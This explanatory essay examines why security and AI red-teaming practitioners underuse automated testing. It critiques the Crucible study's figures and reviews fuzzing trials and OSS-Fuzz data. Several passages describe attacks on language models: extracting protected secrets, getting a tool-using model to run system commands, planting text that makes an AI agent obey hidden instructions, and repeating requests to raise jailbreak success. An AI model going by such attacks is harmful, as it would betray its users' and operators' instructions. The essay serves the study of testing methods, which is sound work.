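# Why security and AI safety practitioners underuse automated testing

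## When does testing by hand count as underusing automation?

In automated testing, a program rather than a person produces the test cases, runs them or judges the results. Software engineers have long used it to look for faults in code, and people who test AI systems now use it to look for ways of making those systems misbehave. It often finds faults that people miss, but many testers still work by hand, switch off the tools they have, or leave the reports unread. Some of these testers would get better results from the tools and others would not, so we can learn little about underuse from counting users and non-users until we have a standard for deciding who would benefit.

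### What the tools do and what people still do

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes and other failures. It began in 1988, when a researcher was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed ordinary programs. To reproduce such crashes deliberately, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a generator of random characters and fed its output to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix. On each version they tested fully, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung.

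In one of these tests, the generator sends up to 100,000 random characters to a program that typesets equations. A script starts the program, checks for the file that Unix leaves after a crash, and saves the input that caused it. A person then has to read the code, find the mistake and correct it. The script counts only crashes and hangs, so a program that printed a wrong answer would pass.

Fuzzers have improved since then. The kind now in wide use alters existing inputs and records which parts of the program each one reaches, so that the search can move towards code it has not yet run (Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*). Add-ons called sanitizers expose some silent faults, for example by forcing a crash when the program mishandles memory. But a person usually still has to write the harness, a small piece of glue code that feeds the fuzzer's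 inputs to the software under test (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*). A person may also have to judge some of the results. When Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*) repeated the original experiment on modern systems, their script flagged any program still running after 300 seconds, and they checked each one by hand in case it was only waiting for more input.

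Static analysis uses a program to search source code for faults without running the code. *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2008) describes FindBugs, a free tool that recognises more than 300 kinds of mistake in Java code. One is a function that only calls itself. A programmer at Sun, the company behind Java, wrote such a function by typing an extra pair of parentheses in a line meant to return a stored value. It would have called itself until the program ran out of memory and failed. FindBugs found five such functions in one build of Sun's own Java software, and Google found and fixed more than 70 in its code.

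A static analyser produces a list of warnings that a person has to review. Testers call this triage, which means separating the warnings that are true and matter from those they can drop. A warning can be true but unimportant. Ayewah and colleagues manually reviewed 379 warnings in one official Java release and attributed only 5 to faulty analysis, but they judged that another 160 concerned code that could never run or faults with little or no effect.

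AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find harmful or insecure behaviour before others do. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studies Crucible, a free site where anyone can attack language models set up as puzzles. In one type of puzzle, the player must extract information that the model is instructed to protect. A player can type into a chat window, read the answer and try again, or write a short program that sends many variations of a prompt. Either way, the site checks whether the attack succeeded.

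Outside a puzzle, there is often no secret to extract, so somebody has to decide whether an answer was harmful. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that current red-teaming methods have no standard definition of success. Testers therefore read the answers themselves or use an automatic judge, a model or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. If they use a judge, they also need a way to check it. Testing entirely by hand requires skilled staff, extensive planning and considerable time, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

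| | Producing cases | Running them | Judging results | Work that stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Program | Program | Program, for crashes and hangs | Writing the harness, finding the cause, fixing it |
| Static analysis | No cases needed | The code does not run | Program flags suspect code | Triage and fixing |
| AI red teaming | Person or program | Person or program | Person, automatic judge or fixed check | Deciding what counts as harm, checking the judge, changing the system |

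Automation is a matter of degree. A red teamer who writes every attack by hand and has a program send them has automated only the running of the tests.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms for judging such choices come from research on people who operate machines. In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the neutral term for an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting a malfunctioning navigation system and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A software team makes a similar error if it releases a program because a fuzzer found no crashes, even though the fuzzer could not detect wrong answers.

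Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms commonly cause it, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without allowing for how rare the danger is. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Parasuraman and Riley say abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Suppose a manager adds a static analyser to every build but gives nobody time for triage, and the developers soon stop reading the warnings. Someone who looked only at the developers would record disuse, though the problem started with the manager.

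Underuse, called disuse from here on, means leaving automation unused, or ignoring its output, when using it would give better results. Without that last condition, every test run by hand would count as disuse. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) treats reliance on automation as a choice between two options, each with an expected outcome. An operator can choose badly by not noticing that both options exist, by misjudging what one of them is worth, or by knowingly picking the worse one.

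### Installed, running, read, acted on

Surveys and usage logs often treat use as a yes-or-no matter, so their results depend heavily on what counts as use. Of the 44 practitioners whom Wolff and colleagues surveyed, 21 had used a fuzzer at some point, but only 20% of the sample used fuzzing as part of their development workflow. It helps to distinguish four levels of use: installing a tool, running it, reading its reports, and acting on them.

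Each step can fail separately. A project can have a fuzzer that tests nothing because the software needed to run it no longer compiles, a problem common enough that *My Fuzzers Won't Build* (Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024) is devoted to it. In Google's early use of FindBugs, which Ayewah and colleagues recount, the later steps failed before they succeeded. Google first ran the tool over all newly submitted Java code and stored the warnings in a database behind a simple web page, but few developers visited the page. They could not tell which version of a file a warning referred to, or whether somebody had already fixed the fault.

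Two of the engineers then spent half their time on triage. Over six months they went through several thousand warnings and filed more than 1,000 bug reports. But two people could not keep up with a growing company, and filing a report often took more effort than fixing the code. So Google moved the warnings into the tool its engineers already used to review one another's changes, where they appeared as comments beside the relevant line. Over the next six months, more than 200 users confirmed or suppressed thousands of warnings. Google ran much the same analyser throughout, so a survey limited to whether it ran static analysis would have had the same result in all three periods.

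### When non-use is a mistake

Whether a tool is worth having depends on what it costs to set up, what each run saves, and how often it will run. Let *S* be the hours of set-up, *M* the hours of manual work that each automated run saves, *T* the hours of triage that each run adds, and *V* the value of the extra faults found per run, expressed in hours. After *n* runs the tool has repaid its cost if

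*n* × (*M* − *T* + *V*) ≥ *S*

In a hypothetical case, an automated testing tool takes 40 hours to set up. Each run saves 6 hours of manual testing but produces 20 reports that take 10 minutes each to triage, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. The net saving is 2 hours and 40 minutes a run, so the tool breaks even on the fifteenth run, not counting the benefit of the extra faults it finds.

The result is very sensitive to triage. With everything else in the invented example unchanged:

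| Minutes to triage one report | Net hours saved per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.33 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 15 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 18 | 0 | Never |

At 18 minutes a report, triage eats up the whole saving, and only the extra faults could justify the tool.

With the original numbers, two testers who have the same tool and skill can both be right to choose differently. A consultant hired to test a product once would spend over 43 hours on set-up and triage to avoid 6 hours of manual work, and so should test by hand unless that single run finds extra faults worth at least 37 hours. A team that tests the same product every week should automate, because it breaks even in the fifteenth week and is about 99 hours ahead after a year. If the set-up carried over between clients, and fitting the existing tool to a new client took only two hours, the consultant would save time by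 automating even a single run.

Mulla and colleagues found that only 5.2% of users on Crucible used automation, but the median user made just 18 attempts, few enough to type out. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the others were wrong to test by hand.

Real cases are harder to calculate, partly because *n* is hard to predict. In *When Should a Test Be Automated?*, Marick (1998) observes that an automated test has a limited life. Suppose a test types telephone numbers into a form to see whether the program rejects invalid ones. If the designers replace the form with a picture of a keypad, the test has nowhere to type and stops working, even though the code that checks the numbers has not changed. If that happens at the tenth run and the break-even point was the fifteenth, the tester has lost time by automating. Marick also notes that most tests of this sort are worth rerunning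 only after the code has changed, because otherwise they will find what they found before. A fuzzer, however, may find something new in unchanged code because it can try new inputs.

*V* is even harder to estimate. Marick recommends that testers count the bugs they miss because of automation, since hours spent automating a test are hours not spent on new manual tests that might have found bugs. Even if an automated test took only 10% more time than a manual one, which Marick thinks is rare, ten automated tests would use up the time for one more manual test. So *V* has to be the faults the tool finds minus the faults the displaced manual tests would have found, and it can be negative. It can also be very large. Wolff and colleagues cite an estimate that a single vulnerability cost the credit agency Equifax 1.7 billion dollars in 2017. A tool that finds nothing in most runs may find a fault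 in one run that justifies all the others, and testers can't know beforehand which run that will be.

A decision to test by hand should therefore be judged by what the tester could reasonably have expected at the time. A consultant may have chosen sensibly even if an attacker later broke into the client's system through a fault that a fuzzer would have caught. A team that tested by hand every week without ever estimating the costs may have been wrong to do so, even if nothing bad happened.

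### Five possible explanations

There are several possible reasons why people still test by hand when the sum favours the tool. They may not know how to write a harness or an attack program, or may not realise that a suitable tool exists. The effort of setting it up may also deter them. Set-up takes hours now and the savings arrive over months, so a capable tester with a deadline keeps putting it off. Testers who don't trust the tool may underestimate *V* and overestimate *T*, expecting fewer real faults and more wasted triage than its record warrants. That is a misjudgement of value in the sense Beck and colleagues describe.

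Incentives are a different kind of reason, because the person deciding need not be making an error. The tester may bear *S* and *T* while the employer or the software's users receive most of *V*. Not using the tool can then be sensible for the tester but still be disuse from the point of view of everyone the software serves.

The fifth explanation is that not using automation is sometimes correct, because the tool would not be worth the investment or because people would find more bugs by spending the same hours testing by hand. Marick came to this view as a contract tester who had wanted to automate as many tests as possible and felt uncomfortable running any test only once. Some of the automated tests found no bugs when they ran again and had no significant prospect of ever finding any, but Marick writes that it took a long time to recognize this as over-automation.

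## Did automation really win in the AI red-teaming data?

The main figures on how AI red teamers fare with and without automation come from Crucible, the free puzzle site. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 of its challenges. Mulla and colleagues grouped the attempts by user and challenge, then checked whether the user ever solved that challenge. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the user-challenge pairs where they used any automation and 47.6% of those where they worked entirely by hand.

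This gap of almost 22 percentage points is not strong evidence of underuse, because users chose their own method and those who automated also made far more attempts. The mix of challenges explains little of the gap, but the number of attempts could explain much of it. We cannot tell from these data how much is due to automation itself.

The Crucible study's seven authors all worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and also develops a platform for automated red teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents the company's red-teaming agent and cites the two success rates as "motivating the case for agentic automation". Pearce and Landers also co-wrote the Crucible study. Dreadnode therefore has a commercial interest in the result, although its researchers published enough detail on each challenge for others to redo much of the arithmetic.

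### How a session came to count as automated

Mulla and colleagues used the pattern and content of the requests to work out who had automated. They first divided the activity into sessions, each a run of submissions by one user to one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. In the clear cases, they counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests in total or more than 40 in any 60 seconds, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer in total. They labelled 7,603 sessions with these rules and reviewed another 159 themselves.

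Next, they trained a classifier on those labels to sort the sessions in between. It relied most on the number of requests, then on the variety of internet addresses they came from and the regularity of their timing. Finally, the language models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions the classifier had rated as probably automated. If either model detected signs of automation, the session counted as automated. This gave 868 automated sessions out of 19,823.

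The counts are slightly inconsistent, because GPT-4o flagged 881 sessions, more than the 868 that at least one model supposedly flagged. The 13-session discrepancy hardly matters, but Claude 3.7 flagged only 580 sessions, so only GPT-4o flagged about a third of the sessions counted as automated.

A user-challenge pair was then counted as automated if at least one of its sessions was. Of the 347 automated pairs, 160 contained only automated sessions and 187 were mixed. In a mixed pair, the user may have found the winning attack manually, but the solve still counted as automated.

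The labels can be wrong in both directions. Someone who types steadily for an hour may look like a script, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably counted some manual sessions as automated. Someone who wrote a short script and solved the challenge on its fifth request counted as manual. The ten-request rule also put nearly all the early quitters in the manual group, so a user who tried a challenge twice and never came back counts as a failure of manual testing.

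### What the 5.2% refers to

In their abstract, Mulla and colleagues give 5.2% as the share of users who employed automation. Elsewhere they call it the share of attacks, and they also write that 3–5% of users automated. The per-challenge figures show that 5.2% is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user automated at least part of the work. Adding up the users on each of the 30 challenges gives 6,627 pairs, and 347 of them, or 5.2%, involved automation.

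The share of users who ever automated could be quite different from 5.2%. It would be 21% if 347 different people had each automated one challenge, and far below 5.2% if a few enthusiasts had automated everything they tried.

Automation was common when counted by attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. These figures fit the recorded total if they are averages per pair, since 347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 is about 214,200, within a hundred of that total. They can't be averages per session, because 868 sessions of 472.5 attempts would make over 410,000, almost twice the recorded total.

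| Counted by | Total | With automation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 19,823 | 868 | 4.4% |
| User-challenge pairs | 6,627 | 347 | 5.2% |
| Attempts | 214,271 | about 164,000 | about 77% |

The last row includes manually typed attempts from mixed pairs. Activity was also very uneven, with one user making 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total.

### Did automation go to the easier challenges?

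The challenges varied widely in difficulty. In puppeteer2, users had to make a model produce a particular phrase, and 95% succeeded. In brig1, they had to get a model with access to outside tools to run system commands, and only 4% succeeded. If people had mostly automated the easy challenges, the automated success rate would be high for that reason alone.

Mulla and colleagues list both success rates for every challenge, which makes a check possible. We can take the manual success rate on each challenge and weight it by the number of automated pairs there. The average then estimates how often manual users would have succeeded if they had tackled the same mix of challenges as the users who automated. Five of the 30 challenges show how much the inputs vary (the number of automated pairs is approximate, because the published percentages are rounded):

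| Challenge | Users | Automated pairs | Success by hand | Success with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 492 | 39 | 84% | 95% |
| puppeteer3 | 336 | 32 | 52% | 72% |
| extractor | 831 | 15 | 33% | 27% |
| brig1 | 311 | 16 | 4% | 6% |
| popcorn | 26 | 22 | 0% | 50% |

On bear4, the 39 automated pairs produced about 37 solves, compared with about 33 expected at the manual rate. Over all 30 challenges, the reweighted manual rate is about 48%, compared with about 69% for automation. This gap is almost the same as the original, so the mix of challenges doesn't explain it.

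Two challenges lower the manual success rate. Nobody solved popcorn or deeptweak by hand, but only about 4 people tried popcorn that way and about 17 tried deeptweak. Together they account for 38 of the automated pairs. Without them, the manual rate rises to about 54% and the automated rate to about 71%, narrowing the gap to 17 points.

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but 17 of those 30 had fewer than ten automated pairs, too few to conclude much about any one challenge. The reweighting also corrects only for how hard a challenge was for users in general, not for how hard it was for the particular person who decided to automate.

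### Eight attempts against 472

Automated pairs contained, on average, 59 times as many attempts as manual ones. More attempts mean more chances to succeed, whether a person or a program makes them.

Over the whole dataset, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the ones before it, a user who made 8 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

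1 − (1 − 0.0197)⁸ ≈ 0.15

and a user who made 472 would succeed almost every time. So a gap much larger than the one on Crucible could arise even if scripts and people sent equally good attacks.

The real success rates were 47.6% and 69.5%, so this simple model gets both wrong. It doesn't account for the difference between easy challenges, which most people solve within a few tries, and ones like brig1, where 55,201 attempts led to 14 solves. Attempts are also not independent, because a script may send hundreds of variations on one bad idea that all fail for the same reason.

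Success per attempt gives the opposite ranking to success per pair. Manual pairs produced about 2,990 solves from some 50,000 attempts, or 60 per thousand. Pairs with automation produced 241 solves from about 164,000 attempts, or 1.5 per thousand. Manual attempts therefore succeeded about 40 times as often, but this isn't a fair comparison either, because an automated attempt takes its user almost no effort and a script keeps trying long after a person would have stopped.

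A rough calculation suggests how much more persistence the manual users might have needed. Suppose each typed attempt had a 6% chance of success and people stopped once they succeeded. About 47.6% would succeed if everyone gave up after 10 or 11 failures, and about 69.5% if everyone gave up after 19 or 20. In practice they would have needed more attempts than that, because people still failing after ten attempts are mostly on hard challenges, where each further attempt has less than a 6% chance, but they might have needed far fewer than 472.

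This problem affects much of the research that relies on the attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this name is misleading because researchers usually count the goals an attacker reached, not the attacks that worked. If the goal is to get a model's help with a phishing website, an attacker who has fifty tries and needs only one to work will reach it more often than an attacker who has a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing these two attackers' rates to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be meaningless even if both numbers were accurate.

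They say a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate validly measures its quantity.

One of their examples fails the condition of comparable quantities. Huang and colleagues attacked a model by varying its text-generation settings. They reported success on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But they generated only one answer per request for the established method, at the end of the search, and 392 for their own, 8 under each of 49 settings, then used a scoring program to pick the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

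Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works without any special attack method. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the earlier evaluation, the best of 17 specialised attack methods reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, while the plain requests reached 31% with one try each. The two evaluations used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Even so, most of the best method's apparent advantage over plain requests disappears when both get a similar number of tries.

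On Crucible, the two success rates compare the best of 8 manual attempts with the best of 472 automated ones, on average, so they don't show whether programs send better attacks than people.

Crucible does better on the accuracy of the measurement, because the site confirms each solve with a signed token. Many other studies rely on an automatic judge, whose mistakes can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. If *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then on average

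reported rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. On Crucible, the uncertain judgement is whether a session was automated, rather than whether it succeeded. If the language models missed automation more often in failed sessions than in successful ones, the reported success rate for automated sessions would be too high.

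Whether to correct for the number of attempts depends on the question. We should compare equal numbers of attempts to find out whether programs devise better attacks than people, but equal hours of work to decide whether a tester should automate, because a large part of automation's benefit is that each attempt takes little work. The Crucible figures don't let us compare equal hours either, because Mulla and colleagues measured time from a user's first submission to the successful one, which leaves out any hours spent writing a script beforehand. Without that set-up time, we can't tell how many of the users who typed their attempts would have gained by automating.

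### Who chose to automate

Crucible's users chose their own methods, so the results may reflect a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joined each group rather than by what the group did. Crucible supplied example code in Python, but adapting it still takes some programming skill. People with that skill may also be more determined and know more about how language models fail. They might have solved more challenges than other users even if they had typed every attempt by hand.

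Skill could explain the whole gap only if the users who automated would have solved about 69% of their challenges by hand, compared with about 48% for other users. That difference is large but not absurd for a free site open to anyone, where 41% of users never solved a challenge. It would help to compare each user's results on the challenges they automated and the ones they didn't, but Mulla and colleagues don't report this.

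Selection can also make automation look worse than it is. Mulla and colleagues note that people have more reason to write a script when a challenge has proved very hard to solve by hand. Suppose 100 people try a challenge by hand and 50 solve it. Of the rest, 30 give up and 20 write a script, which works for 12 of them. The success rate is then 62.5% (50 of 80) for people who worked only by hand and 60% (12 of 20) for those who wrote a script. Automation appears slightly worse, even though it worked for 12 people who had failed by hand.

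The same process could explain an odd result in the study. Mulla and colleagues recommend mixing manual and automated work, with a person finding a promising line of attack and a program then trying many variations of it. Yet the success rate was 63.1% where people mixed the two and 76.9% where they used only automation. Their figures don't refute this advice. Many users in the mixed group had presumably tried by hand first, failed, and then turned to a script. Anyone who solved the challenge quickly by hand never needed a script, so the mixed group probably contains more than its share of hard cases. The automation-only group may include people who arrived with a working script from an earlier challenge.

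The figures don't support the advice either. Mulla and colleagues suggest combining human ideas with automated execution, but someone who did this by thinking up an attack away from the keyboard and then programming it counted as purely automated.

### Was typing faster?

Mulla and colleagues also report that people who succeeded by hand were about 5.2 times as fast as those who automated (the match with the 5.2% of pairs is a coincidence). The figures behind this claim are inconsistent. The median time to a solve was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of 7.7. They also give a median of 22 minutes for all users who solved challenges. The median of a whole group has to lie between the medians of its two parts, so these three figures can't all measure the same thing.

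The text and the table also conflict on individual challenges. For whatistheflag4, the text says manual users took 3.9 minutes and automated users took 25.8 minutes, while the table lists 321.4 hours for manual users and 0.6 hours for automated users. Both could be true if the text gives medians and the table gives averages. The clock keeps running during breaks, so a few people who came back weeks later would greatly raise the average. That can't explain popcorn, for which the text gives a manual solve time of 167 minutes but the table lists no manual solves.

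Even if the figures were consistent, they would be a poor measure of speed. A user who solves a challenge in two minutes of typing has no reason to write a script, so the quick successes end up in the manual group. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### Later studies with more control

Most of Crucible's targets were now-outdated models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral. Several later studies used newer models and tried to compare people and programs more fairly.

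*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with a search program on the same 29 scenarios. In each, the attacker had to plant text that would make an AI agent carry out a hidden instruction. The program used a language model to revise its attacks and could send up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people took part through an online contest with prizes, including 8,000 dollars for first place.

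At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the program succeeded in 69% of them. But a few hundred people usually tried each scenario, while the program had one run at it, so this comparison favours the people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. Nasr and colleagues add that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, and that the program would probably have done better with several independent runs.

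Comparisons between separate exercises are even less reliable. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Some allowed thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some set a fixed number of queries, while others ran until the results levelled off. In a simulation with 22,500 attacks, they changed only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. If people and a program worked from different instructions, a difference in their success rates may therefore have nothing to do with automation. Crucible partly avoids this problem because everyone who attempted a challenge faced the same puzzle.

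Another way to control for differences in skill is to have the same people work both by hand and with automation. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which introduces a tool for rewriting attacks from the viewpoint of invented characters, includes a study of 11 practitioners who all worked by hand in the first session and with automated support later. Because everyone followed that order, any improvement could come from practice, and 11 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

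*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test. In it, 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant fail, both on their own and with AI help. The system built for the study uses a language model to propose three messages at a time, each with a reason it might expose a fault. The person can send a proposal unchanged, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all. After the conversation, the system also flags possible failures and drafts a report. With this help, the mean attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%.

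Skill is a much weaker explanation here than on Crucible, because each person worked both with and without help. Extra attempts could still account for part of the improvement if people sent more messages when they had help.

The result is good evidence that automated suggestions help people find attacks, but weaker evidence for automating the whole job, because a person still chose and sent every message. Park and colleagues also found that people often accepted the system's assessments and draft reports with little change, which could be overreliance if those assessments were wrong. The participants also used a system the researchers had already built, and a tester who has to build one first may still be better off writing the messages by hand.

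## Is automated testing better, and underused, in ordinary software security?

Software engineers have used fuzzers and static analysers for far longer than red teamers have tested language models, so there is better evidence on how these tools perform. That evidence includes a randomised trial, an experiment with two teams of hackers, and years of records from real projects. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and memory errors, but static analysis misses most known vulnerabilities. There is much less evidence that people underuse these tools.

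### A randomised trial on small programs

*NaNofuzz* (Davis, Choi and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison. Davis and colleagues built a small fuzzer, also called NaNofuzz, and compared it with Jest, a popular tool for tests written by hand. The fuzzer tests a single function at the press of a button. It works out what kind of input the function accepts and tries up to 1,000 random inputs in about three seconds. It lists crashes, runs that never finish, and outputs such as infinity or "not a number" at the top of its results. With Jest, engineers think up the inputs and type each one into a test, which the computer then runs.

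The participants were 28 professional software engineers in the United States and Canada. Davis and colleagues paired people with similar experience and flipped a coin to decide which group each person joined. Everyone tested the same six programs, with up to 15 minutes for each. Each group used NaNofuzz on the programs that the other group tested with Jest. The programs were 3 to 57 lines long and contained seven bugs in total.

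| | Jest | NaNofuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs triggered, out of 98 | 74 | 86 |
| Accuracy of bug descriptions, out of 2 | 1.18 | 1.57 |
| Confidence in the testing, out of 5 | 3.08 | 3.70 |
| Average time per program | 9 min 0 s | 6 min 20 s |

All four differences were statistically significant, although the p-values in the abstract don't all match those in the results section.

Nine of the 12 extra bugs came from one program that looped forever on certain inputs. All 14 engineers who tested it with NaNofuzz triggered the fault, compared with 5 of the 14 who used Jest. On the four shortest programs, engineers triggered 55 bugs with each tool, but those using NaNofuzz took 38% less time.

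On the longest program, NaNofuzz saved almost no time, and only half of its users triggered both bugs. Three users ran NaNofuzz several times, saw nothing obviously wrong and concluded that the program had no bugs. NaNofuzz users were also more confident, which suggests that such overreliance could be a wider problem.

The trial favoured the fuzzer in two ways. First, Davis and colleagues chose programs that fail in ways NaNofuzz can recognise and told everyone to look for those failures, so a believable but wrong number would not have counted. Second, they set up the tool in advance, so the participants did almost none of that work. The result is good evidence that a fuzzer saves time on crashes and similar failures once somebody has it working.

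Other test generators have done worse. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which EvoSuite, a tool that writes whole sets of tests, put its users at a disadvantage. EvoSuite takes each test's expected result from what the program currently does, so the tests all pass even when the code is wrong. An engineer has to read them and find the ones that check for a wrong answer, which may be harder than writing tests from scratch.

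### One target or a thousand

In most security work, someone has to spend hours getting a fuzzer running on the target, and they could spend those hours studying the code instead. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues (2020), in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, tested two ways of spending this time. In the depth-first strategy, a team studies a few important programs persistently. In the breadth-first strategy, it does the minimum needed to start a fuzzer on each of many programs, then leaves it running and moves on. If a program proves difficult, a novice writes down what they have learned and passes it to someone more experienced.

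Twelve people from US Cyber Command took part in the study in November 2019. Most of the original 15 applicants had less than two years of hacking experience. Nosco and colleagues grouped the 12 by experience, then divided them at random into two teams of six. After a day of training and skill tests, Team A worked depth-first and Team B breadth-first for four days, and then the teams swapped methods.

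All the targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. For the depth-first work, Nosco and colleagues chose two programs that accept network connections by default, the web server uhttpd and the remote-login server dropbear. For the breadth-first work, participants could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and the team leaders encouraged them to pick ones they could deal with in two hours.

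Afterwards, Nosco and colleagues ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each time, because fuzzing involves chance. They used a program to remove duplicate bugs and counted the rest.

| Team and strategy | Week | Harnesses | Bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, depth-first | 1 | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| B, breadth-first | 1 | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| A, breadth-first | 2 | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
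| B, depth-first | 2 | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Across both teams combined, breadth-first work found an average of 75 bugs per run, and depth-first work found about 7. The teams wrote five times as many harnesses when they worked breadth-first, and each harness found about twice as many bugs. Several of the bugs let a program write outside its own area of memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a machine, and all of these came from breadth-first work.

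The participants preferred working breadth-first. In hourly surveys they reported less frustration and doubt, and more time spent writing harnesses. All 12 said it was easier to start with and easier for a novice to contribute to. The published p-values imply that 10 of the 12 judged it more effective and 11 would rather lead a project that way. But they felt less like part of a team when working this way. All of them said they had learned something, although their scores on the three skill tests did not differ significantly (p = 0.02024, just above the study's cutoff of 0.020).

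Nosco and colleagues report p = 0.002 for the difference in bugs, and a test that treats each 24-hour run as one observation reproduces that figure. Repeated runs of the same harnesses differ only in the fuzzer's random choices, so the test shows that chance in the fuzzing doesn't explain the gap, but not that other teams would get the same result. Only two teams took part, though both did far better breadth-first, and they tried the strategies in opposite orders. The two team leaders were also investigators on the study, which proposed the breadth-first strategy as an improvement.

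An obvious objection is that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and easier ones. Nosco and colleagues agree, but argue that this is why breadth-first works, since real systems contain many programs and a team that commits to one misses the easy bugs in the rest. That is a good answer for someone who wants to find as many bugs as possible in a whole system, but not for an owner who needs to know whether attackers can break in through the remote-login server, because the owner can't learn that from bugs in other packages. Four days is also a short time for deep study. Nosco and colleagues mention a depth-first project by Google researchers that found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year.

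The experiment suggests that a team with many possible targets should run fuzzers on them before its people commit to one. It does not compare automated testing with manual testing, because both strategies used fuzzers.

### What a total of 50,000 bugs can show

The largest record of automated testing comes from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. As of May 2025, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

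Most of these bugs had got past the people who wrote and reviewed the code, so fuzzers do find many bugs that people miss. The total can't show whether people would have found fewer with the same effort, because nobody ran that comparison. The total also grows every year, whether or not the service is efficient.

Gaynor, in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* (2019), describes adding two image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz. Other people had already fuzzed and audited both programs widely, and one of them had said that no trivial fuzzing bugs remained in ImageMagick. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues in each program within hours and eventually found more than 425 across the two. This shows that continuous, large-scale fuzzing can find many issues that audits and occasional fuzzing have missed. It doesn't show that fuzzers find more than people do, because the earlier work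 also included fuzzing.

The bugs vary widely in importance. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) sorted 23,907 OSS-Fuzz reports from 2016 to 2020 by type. About 52% were faults such as time-outs and crashes, which mainly stop a program from working. Another 14% could expose private data in memory. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which can corrupt memory and let an attacker run their own code. About 13% were flaky, meaning the same input did not reliably reproduce the failure.

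*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers about a million fuzzing sessions in 878 OSS-Fuzz projects, reports that many bugs are found in the early stages of fuzzing. A project that has never used a fuzzer may therefore gain more from its first sessions than one already in OSS-Fuzz would from its next thousand.

### Faults that fuzzers miss

A fuzzer misses a fault if its inputs never reach the faulty code, never trigger the fault, or never produce a failure the fuzzer can detect.

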